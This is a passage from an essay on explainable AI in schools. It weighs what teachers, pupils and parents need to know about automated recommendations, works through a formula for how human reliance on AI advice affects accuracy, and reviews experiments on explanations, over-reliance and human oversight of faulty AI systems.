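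A teacher who has only the figure of 72% might be tempted to make up a reason when a boy's father asks for one, and he would have no way of knowing that she had. She would do better to go through the boy's marks and decide for herself whether the placement makes sense. A conscientious teacher can therefore manage without an explanation, but only by doing much of the work that the system should have saved her.

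Explanations take time as well. A teacher with five classes of 30 would need five hours to spend two minutes on each pupil's explanation. Bellas and colleagues warn that AI systems could easily use up teachers' time if they are hard to operate or teachers have to explain them to learners. They also worry that people will come to see explanations as more important than the problems they are trying to solve. A busy teacher may not read the explanations, so a school cannot assume that she has weighed the reasons just because they appeared on her screen.

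It would be more realistic to ask a teacher to read the full explanation only when the system disagrees with her, when a pupil is close to the cut-off, or when a parent asks. For the rest, a line or two may be enough. Bellas and colleagues give a sample explanation at two levels of detail. The short version says that the system used quiz results to find areas for improvement. The longer one says that it combined several quizzes, weighted each question by difficulty and identified algebraic factoring as the student's weakest skill. The longer version gives the teacher something to check against the student's written work.

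### Explanations that teach

A learner can benefit from an explanation even if the recommendation is right and nobody disputes it. If a boy learns that a program chose an exercise because he got three out of four questions on common denominators wrong, he finds out what he has not mastered and can plan his revision. Psychologists call this kind of thinking about one's own learning metacognition.

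Many tutoring programs already show learners something similar. The program keeps a learner model, its estimate of what the student knows, and an open learner model shows the student part of that estimate. Khosravi and colleagues describe one in RiPPLE, a platform on which university students write questions and answer each other's. A bar for each topic shows the student's estimated competence, and a line shows the class average. The recommended questions appear on the same page and are easier on topics the student is still learning and harder on topics where he has shown mastery, so he can see roughly why he got each one. He can also disagree, for example because he knows the topic but misread two questions.

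An explanation has to be about the subject to teach a student anything. "Missed homework: +20 points" may accurately explain a prediction, but a student can't learn anything about fractions from it. The explanation also has to be accurate about what the student knows. Khosravi and colleagues warn that a model that overestimates mastery can give students false confidence before an exam. They also cite a review of learning dashboards in which none of the studies had data on students' learning tactics and strategies. Without such data, a dashboard can show a student that he is weak in fractions, but not that he would do better if he tried problems instead of rereading his notes.

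Explanations can change behaviour for the worse, too. Some RiPPLE users avoided questions they were unsure about, often the ones they most needed to try, because a wrong answer would lower their rating. The platform also flagged peer reviews that were shallow or too similar to earlier ones, and offered tips for improving them. About 65% of the students submitted their flagged reviews anyway. Some made tiny changes in the hope of escaping the flag.

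Gaming a recommendation system is particularly harmful in education. A loan applicant who learns that her debts are too high and pays some off becomes a safer borrower, but a student can raise his score without learning the material. Bellas and colleagues give the sample rule that students who score below 70% on fractions exercises should get more of them. A boy who knows this rule can copy a friend's answers to avoid the extra work, and the program will then give him harder exercises, which he is even less able to do. Schools can reduce the temptation by keeping practice scores out of his grades. They can also explain the skill he needs without giving the exact cut-off, although his parents may need the cut-off if they want to challenge a placement.

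Reading about an exercise also takes time away from doing it, and not every student benefits. In one program that Khosravi and colleagues describe, explanations of hints helped less conscientious students learn but not the more conscientious ones. In *XAI-Ed*, Abu-Rasheed, Cukurova and colleagues, the organisers of a workshop on the subject, treat the learning value of explanations as an open question. Some explanations probably do help students learn, so schools have reason to try them and test the results, but not to attach one to every exercise.

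### Education compared with medicine and criminal justice

Explanations are arguably at least as urgent in other fields. A wrong diagnosis can kill a patient, and a wrong risk score can keep a defendant in jail. Prisoners are less free to leave than pupils, and a criminal record can affect later risk scores much as a remedial placement affects later marks. Judges also have to give reasons. Vulnerability and the duty to justify decisions are good arguments for explanation in schools, but they don't make education a special case. If a government could inspect only a few systems, it should probably start with those used in hospitals and courts.

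Education differs from medicine more clearly in its purpose, which includes teaching pupils to make choices themselves. Some patients must learn from explanations, such as people with diabetes who manage their own insulin, but for most treatments learning is secondary to recovery. A tutoring program that chooses perfect exercises but leaves a pupil unable to choose his own has failed at part of its job. It may make thousands of these choices over his years at school, and people will review hardly any of them.

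This also changes how much explanation a school should give up for accuracy. Alex John London's argument for opaque but accurate systems is persuasive when a correct diagnosis matters most. In a school, a slightly worse choice of exercise does little harm, and a pupil who understands the choice may gain more than he loses. Often the school may not have to choose between explanation and accuracy. Khosravi and colleagues cite a comparison of models that estimate what students know, in which logistic regression, a simple and readable method, outperformed deep learning on datasets of moderate size and on those with very many answers per student. Deep learning did better on large datasets and where precise timing mattered. Among the educational systems that Khosravi and colleagues found, most used readable models rather than explanations added afterwards.

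### What the teacher, the pupil and the parent need to know

Bellas and colleagues describe a fictional 10-year-old, Emma, whose tutoring program gives her extra work on fractions. Her teacher receives a detailed report on her progress and what contributed to it, and her parents get a brief account of how the program identified her difficulty and adapted her tasks. The boy recommended for the remedial group, his teacher and his parents would also need different explanations, because each can do different things about the placement. The explanations below are invented.

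| Reader | What they have to decide | A suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Whether to accept the recommendation, and what to teach first | Risk of missing the standard: 72%. Fractions test: +25 points. Missed homework: +20. Attendance: −3. The system has no data on illness or family circumstances and is less accurate for pupils who joined this year. |
| Pupil | What to practise, and whether to tell someone about a mistake | You had trouble adding fractions with different denominators, and five pieces of homework are missing. The smaller group will start with these fractions. You can take another test in December. If we have got something wrong, tell your teacher. |
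| Parent | Whether to challenge the placement, and how to help at home | His teacher made this decision after considering advice from a computer program. The program uses test marks, homework and attendance. She will review the placement in December. You can ask for an earlier review, and ten minutes of fractions practice a day would help him. |

The teacher needs to know about the system's weaknesses because she may have information it lacks. The boy has little use for the 72% figure, and it could convince him that he will fail. But the school should not mislead him by saying the group is a reward. Bellas and colleagues say that the basic and detailed versions of an explanation must not contradict each other. This is a sensible test, since he may hear the detailed version from his parents that evening.

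His parents need to know who made the decision and how to question it, which a list of inputs does not show. If they appeal, they also have a claim to the detailed figures. But they should not receive everything the teacher sees, because an explanation based on similar past pupils could reveal another child's marks, especially in a small school where people can guess who that child was.

People also differ in how much control they want. Khosravi and colleagues describe a system that analysed how nursing students worked together in simulated emergencies and showed the rules behind its comments, such as how often to check a patient's vital signs. The educators wanted to change the rules, for example to make them more lenient for first-year students. The students did not feel able to change them, but they appreciated knowing what the task required. Issa and Romeike (2026) treat explanation as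 a form of teaching that should lead to understanding. If they are right, the school ought to check whether the boy can say in his own words what he needs to practise.

Even three good explanations would not show whether the system is fair to different groups of pupils. The report by Bellas and colleagues includes a sample alert that girls receive 30% fewer advanced tasks than boys who perform equally well. The explanation for each girl could look reasonable, so her parents depend on the school to compare the groups and tell them what it finds.

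## When an explanation can improve a decision, in theory

The argument from autonomy assumes that a teacher who sees the reasons for a recommendation will be better at judging it. A short calculation can separate that effect from a simpler one, in which the explanation only makes her agree more often.

### The accuracy of a person who receives advice

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as the ordinary or the remedial group, and one of them is correct. The AI is right with probability p. The teacher follows right recommendations at rate c and wrong ones at rate w. She can reach the correct answer in two ways. Either the AI is right and she follows it, which has probability p × c, or the AI is wrong and she rejects it, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − w). Adding the two gives:

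accuracy = pc + (1 − p)(1 − w)

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use the same sum, adding the right recommendations a person accepts to the wrong ones she overrides. The table applies it, with invented rates, to 100 pupils and a system with p = 0.8, so 80 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong.

| Situation | Follows right advice (c) | Follows wrong advice (w) | Accuracy | Errors caught, of 20 |
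|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 74% | 10 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 0.9 | 0.6 | 80% | 8 |
| Explanation that improves discernment | 0.9 | 0.3 | 86% | 14 |
| Teacher accepts everything | 1.0 | 1.0 | 80% | 0 |

The persuasive explanation raises both rates by 0.1. The teacher's accuracy rises by 6 points, but she catches fewer of the AI's errors. In general, raising both rates by d changes accuracy by d × (2p − 1), which is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time. A researcher who measured only accuracy would call this explanation a success, even if the school relied on the teacher to catch the AI's mistakes. Only the accuracy in the third row is higher than the 80% that the AI would achieve alone.

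Two explanations can produce the same accuracy through opposite behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is right 70% of the time and a person who follows half of its recommendations at random, which makes her right half the time. Either explanation raises her accuracy to 60%. With the first, she follows only 30 of every 100 recommendations, rejecting all 30 wrong ones but also 40 correct ones. With the second, she follows 90, including all 30 wrong ones.

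In real data, too, overall accuracy rose while oversight got worse. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides when they disagree. The procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, but about 4.5 points more accurate overall, because the AI was right 77% of the time.

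Berger and colleagues also used signal detection theory to score separately how well people tell right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice in general. Four of their ten datasets included explanations, and across those four, receiving explanations did not change either score in a consistent direction.

### Beating the AI alone

A person who checks recommendations improves on the AI only if her accuracy is greater than p:

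pc + (1 − p)(1 − w) > p

Subtracting pc from both sides gives:

(1 − p)(1 − w) > p(1 − c)

The left side is the share of cases in which she rejects wrong advice, and the right side is the share in which she rejects correct advice. To do better than the AI, she has to catch more errors than she creates. In the first row of the table, she catches 10 errors but rejects 16 correct recommendations, so she ends up 6 points below the AI.

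People often fail this test. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to right advice only 34% of the time, but rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Right advice was more common, so on these averages they would have rejected more right recommendations than wrong ones (about 14 and 10 in every 100 cases), even though the 80% alone suggests they did well.

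The test gets harder to pass as AI systems improve. If p is 0.95 and w is 0.5, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the teacher catches 25 of them. To do better than the AI alone, she must reject fewer than 25 of the 950 right recommendations, or about 2.6%. At p = 0.99 the limit falls to about 0.5%. Schoeffer and colleagues give a related limit that doesn't depend on how skilled the person is. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice must do worse than the AI, because even someone who catches all 10 errors in 100 cases will also reject more than 10 right recommendations.

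A teacher could still meet the condition with a very good system if she overruled it only when she knew a specific fact missing from its data, such as a pupil's recent bereavement. A general feeling that the system is wrong about a pupil would rarely be reliable enough.

Her attention may also fade. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among many projects. If the worker underestimates the AI, results still improve with better systems, but more slowly. If the worker overestimates it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI leads to worse results overall. By the accuracy formula, for example, the discerning teacher in the table reaches 86% with a system that is right 80% of the time. If the school buys one that is right 85% of the time and she stops checking, accuracy drops to 85%.

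Paying people for accuracy may not keep them checking an AI's advice. A person who catches half of all errors and never rejects correct advice raises accuracy from 80% to 90% with one AI, but only from 99% to 99.5% with a better one. A bonus for each percentage point gained would have to be 20 times as large with the better AI to pay the same for this work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. A school that wants teachers to check a very accurate system should probably give them time to do it instead of rewarding results.

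A person can also beat the AI by luck, especially in a small experiment. If a system gets 7 of 10 cases right and a person follows 7 of its recommendations chosen at random, she has an 18.3% chance of beating it, according to Schoeffer and colleagues. Unless the number of decisions is large, a result above the AI's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a person can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

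### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can raise c and lower w only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. In their main example, an AI reports whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and spend her effort on the mazes where the drawn path crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

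Even in a maze, a path can confirm the AI's answer but can't rule it out. If the path crosses a wall, another path may still exist. Some answers also need more than one path to confirm. If the maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, a path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

An AI that is usually wrong can still help if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Suppose people recognise every error, accept the AI's right answers and work out the rest themselves. Someone who is 80% accurate alone then reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, and someone who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. Neither reaches 100%, because with so many possible answers, rejecting a wrong one doesn't reveal the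 right one. It does in the accuracy formula above, which assumes only two possible answers.

Most explanations don't allow such checks. A feature attribution might highlight the words "wowed" and "engaging" to explain why the AI classified a film review as positive, when the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The explanation is plausible even though the answer is wrong. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the person then rejects the answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from the beginning.

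Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI advice did better than both the AI alone and unaided people. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. Making checking easier is also not always enough. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), written explanations sped up checking but also led people to miss errors.

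A school can apply the idea to some recommendations but not others. If a program takes two marks off an algebra solution and points to a wrong sign in the third line, the teacher can check that line. If a program predicts in September that a pupil will miss the standard in June, the teacher can't yet confirm the prediction from anything on her screen.

Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. The program may have found the algebra mistake by a process unrelated to signs, but the sign is still wrong. This is a good point about accuracy, but the argument from warranted trust still requires a faithful explanation.

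### The value of an explanation to an ideal decision-maker

Some errors are impossible to catch. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records who receive the same recommendation, after which one repays and the other defaults. Nobody could have told from the records which recommendation was right. Researchers need to know how much better anyone could have done before they blame an explanation for poor results.

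Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, calculate this by imagining an ideal decision-maker. She knows how often each combination of facts goes with each outcome, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves her expected result. Suppose 30% of pupils need the remedial group. If she knew nothing about individual pupils, she would put them all in the ordinary group and be right 70% of the time. If the pupils' records let her be right 85% of the time, they are worth 15 percentage points. A teacher who has only those records cannot be expected to do better than 85%, even with an explanation drawn from them.

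Guo and colleagues then prove that an explanation is worth nothing to the ideal decision-maker. The proof has three steps:

1. A procedure computes the explanation from the pupil's data and the AI's prediction.
2. The ideal decision-maker already has both, so she could compute the explanation herself.
3. By a theorem of the mathematician David Blackwell, a signal that someone can compute from information they already have cannot improve their best expected result.

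Anyone who provides explanations therefore assumes that people don't use the available information perfectly. That is a safe assumption, but it means an explanation has to help people get more out of information they already have. For example, "Missed homework: +20 points" adds no information beyond the homework record and the prediction, but it may keep a teacher from overlooking the record.

Guo and colleagues distinguish three quantities that researchers should measure in order. The first is the largest improvement in decisions that the available information could allow, which is 15 points in the example. The second is how much of that improvement is left after accounting for the information already in people's own decisions. If the teachers' unaided placements contain enough information for an ideal decision-maker to be right 83% of the time, only 2 of the 15 points are left to gain.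 The third is how much the explanation improves people's decisions in an experiment.

They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews did barely better than chance on their own, so they had a lot to gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words, which explain nothing, raised it by 7, so much of the gain probably came from people agreeing more with an accurate system. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Their own judgements already contained nearly all the information that the explanations could offer, and none of the explanations raised accuracy by more than about a point. Guo and colleagues point out that the experimenters could have predicted this from a pilot test without explanations.

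They also disagree with Fok and Weld, arguing that an explanation that verifies nothing can still help if it leads people to use other information better. Suppose a note tells a teacher that the placement system is less accurate for pupils who joined this year. The note doesn't show whether the recommendation for one new boy is right, but it gives her a reason to ask him some fractions questions, which could reveal an error she would have missed. If she knew nothing about him or the subject, the note would help her much less. According to Guo and colleagues, people with no prior knowledge can benefit only from an explanation that directly indicates the answer, for example by giving the probability that the AI is right.

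This objection is correct, but it shows only that such explanations could help. Fok and Weld's requirement is too strict as a general rule, but it is easier for a designer to apply. Verifiable explanations also have the better record so far.

The person's information has to differ from the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat the AI's advice as independent of their own information even when both are based on the same evidence. For example, a teacher may worry about a boy because of his fractions mark, then feel surer when the system recommends the remedial group. If the explanation shows that the system used the same mark, she may notice that she is counting it twice.

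### What a measure of accuracy leaves out

All these calculations need a correct answer. Guo and colleagues require researchers to define the true state of the world and assign a value to each outcome. A school cannot easily do either for placements. It rarely learns which placements were right, and teachers may disagree about whether it is worse to hold back a capable pupil or to leave a struggling one behind. The accuracy formula treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Schoeffer and colleagues offer scores that weight errors differently, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

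Average accuracy can also hide unfairness. The discerning teacher makes 14 mistakes in 100 placements. If 10 of those mistakes involve the 20 pupils who arrived recently, her accuracy is 50% for them and 95% for everyone else. An explanation that drew her attention to this gap could be valuable even if her overall accuracy stayed the same. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people overrode more recommendations when explanations highlighted gendered features, and fewer when they highlighted only relevant ones, but became no better at choosing which to override.

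The formula doesn't include responsibility. A teacher who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 90% of the time scores higher than the discerning teacher in the table, but may be unable to justify any of her decisions. Fok and Weld limit their argument to performance for this reason, and acknowledge that explanations may serve fairness, legal compliance or the discovery of new knowledge.

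The formula also describes decisions at a single point in time, with fixed rates. Berger and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI advice may lose the skill they need to judge it. That loss would raise w over the years. Explanations might slow it, or even teach people patterns they can use without the AI. For a pupil choosing his own exercises, that could matter more than the accuracy of any choice today.

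## Experiments on explanations in general and medical decisions

Researchers can test whether reasons help people assess recommendations by giving some people a recommendation with reasons and others the same recommendation without reasons. Doctors and judges are expensive and hard to recruit, so many of these experiments use members of the public and tasks that need no training, such as deciding whether a review is positive.

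### The standard experiment

Researchers choose cases whose correct answers they know and randomly assign participants to decide alone, to see the AI's recommendation, or to see the recommendation with an explanation. Some recommendations are wrong. Researchers often plant these errors to control how many there are, and the "AI" may be just a list of answers written in advance.

To find out what explanations add, researchers have to compare people's accuracy with explained recommendations to their accuracy with unexplained ones. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone, 78% with recommendations and 79% with explained recommendations (invented figures). It would be true that explained advice raised accuracy by 9 points, but the explanations contributed only 1 of those points.

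How good the AI is compared with the people it advises also matters. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier experiments in which explained advice improved people's decisions, but in each of them the AI would have done better alone. In a task on predicting hypoxemia (low blood oxygen), people scored 0.66 alone, the AI scored 0.81, and the two together scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a gain may only mean that people agreed with the AI more often.

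### Small average gains

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks with right or wrong answers. Haag combined results from different tasks using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means a gain of 5 percentage points.

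People who received advice with an explanation did much better than people who decided alone (an effect of 0.52, from 4,589 participants). They did only slightly better than people who received advice without an explanation (0.09, from 7,706 participants). With the same standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of less than one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16, so the true average effect could be close to zero.

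The effect may well be smaller than 0.09, because weaker studies reported larger gains. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether the researchers had described how they assigned people to groups and whether they had later excluded many participants. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag's rating was also fairly lenient, because a study still counted as low-risk if its only fault was that the researchers had not published their analysis plan in advance.

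No type of explanation clearly did better than the others. Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, explanations with similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that a type of explanation may suit one task and not another. Haag cites an experiment on medical images in which explanations of why the AI had classified an image as it did were associated with better performance and less mental effort than explanations of how the model worked or what would have changed its answer.

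Haag concludes that the benefit of explanations depends heavily on the circumstances, but the data only partly support this. About half of the variation between results was more than chance would produce, but most of that excess came from five unusual results out of 68. When Haag removed them, the average effect hardly changed (0.10) and the remaining results agreed fairly well. Most of these experiments therefore seem to have found a similar, very small effect.

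Even this small gain may come from persuasion rather than better judgement, because Haag pooled overall accuracy.

### Outcome feedback

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined whether people with AI advice do better than the AI would alone, which Haag's comparison doesn't show. Their meta-analysis of 74 studies, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), compared each human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone, and found that on average the pair did worse. Pairs tended to do better than the stronger partner when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made pairs do better than the stronger partner.

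Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that the experiments had given people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies included outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answers as they go along. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the data and got the results below. A negative figure means that the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, on a standardised scale like Haag's. The brackets give the range that probably contains the true value.

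| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Advice without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

Only the loss in the top left is clearly different from zero. The apparent gain beside it could be a small loss, but there is fairly good evidence that the two effects differ. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

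The pattern makes sense because a person who sees that the AI relied on a certain feature, and then learns that the AI was wrong, can be more careful the next time that feature appears. If she never learns the correct answers, she can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback. Researchers who provided it may also have chosen easier tasks, paid people differently or used a weaker AI, and any of these could have produced the gain. Berger and colleagues list only five publications that combined feedback with explanations. Three of the seven tasks in them come from Bansal and colleagues, who chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. A person and an AI working together have their best chance of doing well when they are about equally accurate. People in that study also beat both the AI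 and unaided people when they had only a recommendation and a confidence figure, so the explanations were not the reason they did better.

Testing the idea properly would require four randomly assigned groups, one for each cell of the table. If feedback proves necessary, schools could provide it more easily for marking than for placements.

### Explanations that persuade

The best-known experiments on how people use explanations date from 2020 to 2022. The AI systems in them were simulated or are now obsolete, but their findings about how people respond to advice are probably less out of date.

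Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online. Some classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. After each item, participants saw whether they had been correct, and they earned money for right answers. In the review tasks, they also got a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not earn by copying the AI.

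Every group that received advice saw the AI's confidence, and some groups also saw explanations. The explanations were highlighted words or sentences that supported the AI's answer for the reviews, and short written arguments for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with advice and a confidence figure, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Explanations did not significantly raise accuracy in the other two tasks either. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This is the same effect as that of the persuasive explanation in the earlier calculation, except that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

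The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation did about 5 points better than those who saw only the confidence figure. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes in this task, so they learned to rely on it less. This would fit Berger's idea about feedback, but it is a guess made after the results were known.

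Better explanations did not improve people's accuracy. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in the reviews by hand. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these hand-picked explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence figure, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. To make people more careful, the hand-picked explanations also showed the evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to work out the correct answer themselves, and overall accuracy did not improve.

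Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among those whose comments the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they used them for this purpose. Others said the highlighting helped them read faster. This is a benefit, but a reader who skips to the highlighted sentence may miss another that contradicts it.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found similar persuasion in an online experiment where people predicted which university students would drop out. Participants decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion, which for some came with a written description of how much each piece of data had mattered. Among readers of this description with no previous experience of AI, 77% of those who had started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, but 73% of those who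 had started out right switched to its wrong one, so they barely distinguished good suggestions from bad. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

### Cheap and expensive checks

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make errors much easier to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed this with mazes like Fok and Weld's example. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

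Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. A highlighted path saves little effort in a small maze but a lot in a large one. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

In the first of their five studies, with 340 participants, the highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw it followed wrong advice less often. They also made more correct decisions overall, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all advice.

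The explanation's format mattered as much as its content. Other participants read the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which gave the same information as the highlighting. But they had to match every word to a square in the maze, and they followed wrong advice about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group followed the AI's wrong advice, but the group had only 15 people.

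People also followed wrong advice less often when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits with a recommendation alone or fewer credits with an explained one. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. The sums were tiny (100 credits were worth 10 cents), but the choices fit the idea that people value an explanation for the effort it saves.

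This is the clearest evidence that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but it comes from a very favourable case. A path through a maze is either possible or not, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people can't necessarily tell from feature attributions whether a prediction is right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

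Designers can try to make people think harder about explanations, instead of making the explanations easier to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this, which they call cognitive forcing. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

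The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals and overlooked it in the rest. Participants also saw a list of the ingredients it had recognised, so they could have noticed that the rice, say, was missing. The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient.

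| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The middle column shows how strong over-reliance can be. People could identify the ingredient about half the time by themselves, but almost never did so after seeing wrong advice with an explanation. Cognitive forcing helped, but people still did much worse than without the AI.

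Cognitive forcing also left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the figures in the table imply that people with cognitive forcing did roughly 5 points worse than the others when the AI was right. Cognitive forcing would therefore not help a designer who wants more correct decisions overall, but it might suit one who needs a person to catch serious errors. People also tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they trusted and liked the system more, so a school that chose software by asking teachers which version they preferred could end up with the one whose mistakes they catch less often.

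The experiment can't show whether explanations caused the over-reliance, because Buçinca and colleagues had no group that received advice without explanations. It also doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking, since the three methods did not differ significantly. People who enjoy difficult thinking seemed to improve more than others at giving fully correct answers, which included the choice of replacement, but both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to remove.

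*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In this trial, the researchers asked 48 people with medical training to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each sound. The others listened, gave their own answer and could revise it after seeing the recommendation.

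The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, and then made it worse as the experiment went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also didn't match the sound, a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. Those who decided before seeing the advice did no better overall. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, those who decided first ended up with its answer 48% of the time. Their unaided answers had not become significantly worse during the experiment, so in many cases they had reached the right answer and then abandoned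 it.

The 13-point gap is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, because each group had only 24 people, their scores varied widely, and the block contained only ten sounds. But the trial does not support the hope that deciding first protects people from a failing system. It did not compare explained with unexplained advice, so it provides no direct evidence about explanations.

The participants may have had good reason to give way. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, then whenever they disagree, she should think there is about an 86% chance that the AI is right. If she makes up her own mind first, she can see that she disagrees with the AI, but a single disagreement looks like evidence that she is wrong.

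She should have learned more from a series of disagreements. With those two accuracies, she and the AI would disagree on roughly two sounds in ten, compared with eight if the AI were always wrong. A doctor who kept count would have had good reason to suspect the AI, but few seem to have done so. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI.

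Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should watch for such failures, since they can monitor far more cases than a busy doctor. Asking people to decide first could help with this, even if it doesn't improve individual decisions, because it records what they thought before the advice influenced them. A school could compare teachers' first placements with the system's recommendations each term and investigate any sudden rise in disagreement.

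### What short sessions cannot show

All the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-analysed took place in a laboratory or online, and none in people's ordinary work. Of their 370 experimental conditions, 332 involved only one session, and participants typically judged about 30 cases. Such a session shows how people treat an unfamiliar system in their first half hour or so. After three years, a teacher might know which pupils a system tends to misjudge, or she might have stopped reading its explanations. Haag also had to leave out studies that gave explanations only after each task, to help people with the next one, although explanations may be most useful for learning when given this way.

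Participants may not read the explanations that an experiment is testing. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the answer that was clearly wrong. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The case was easy and the AI agreed with their first answer, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. If an explanation has no effect in a short experiment, it may be useless, or people may have ignored it. When a person and the AI make the same mistake, the person will probably not read an explanation that could reveal it.

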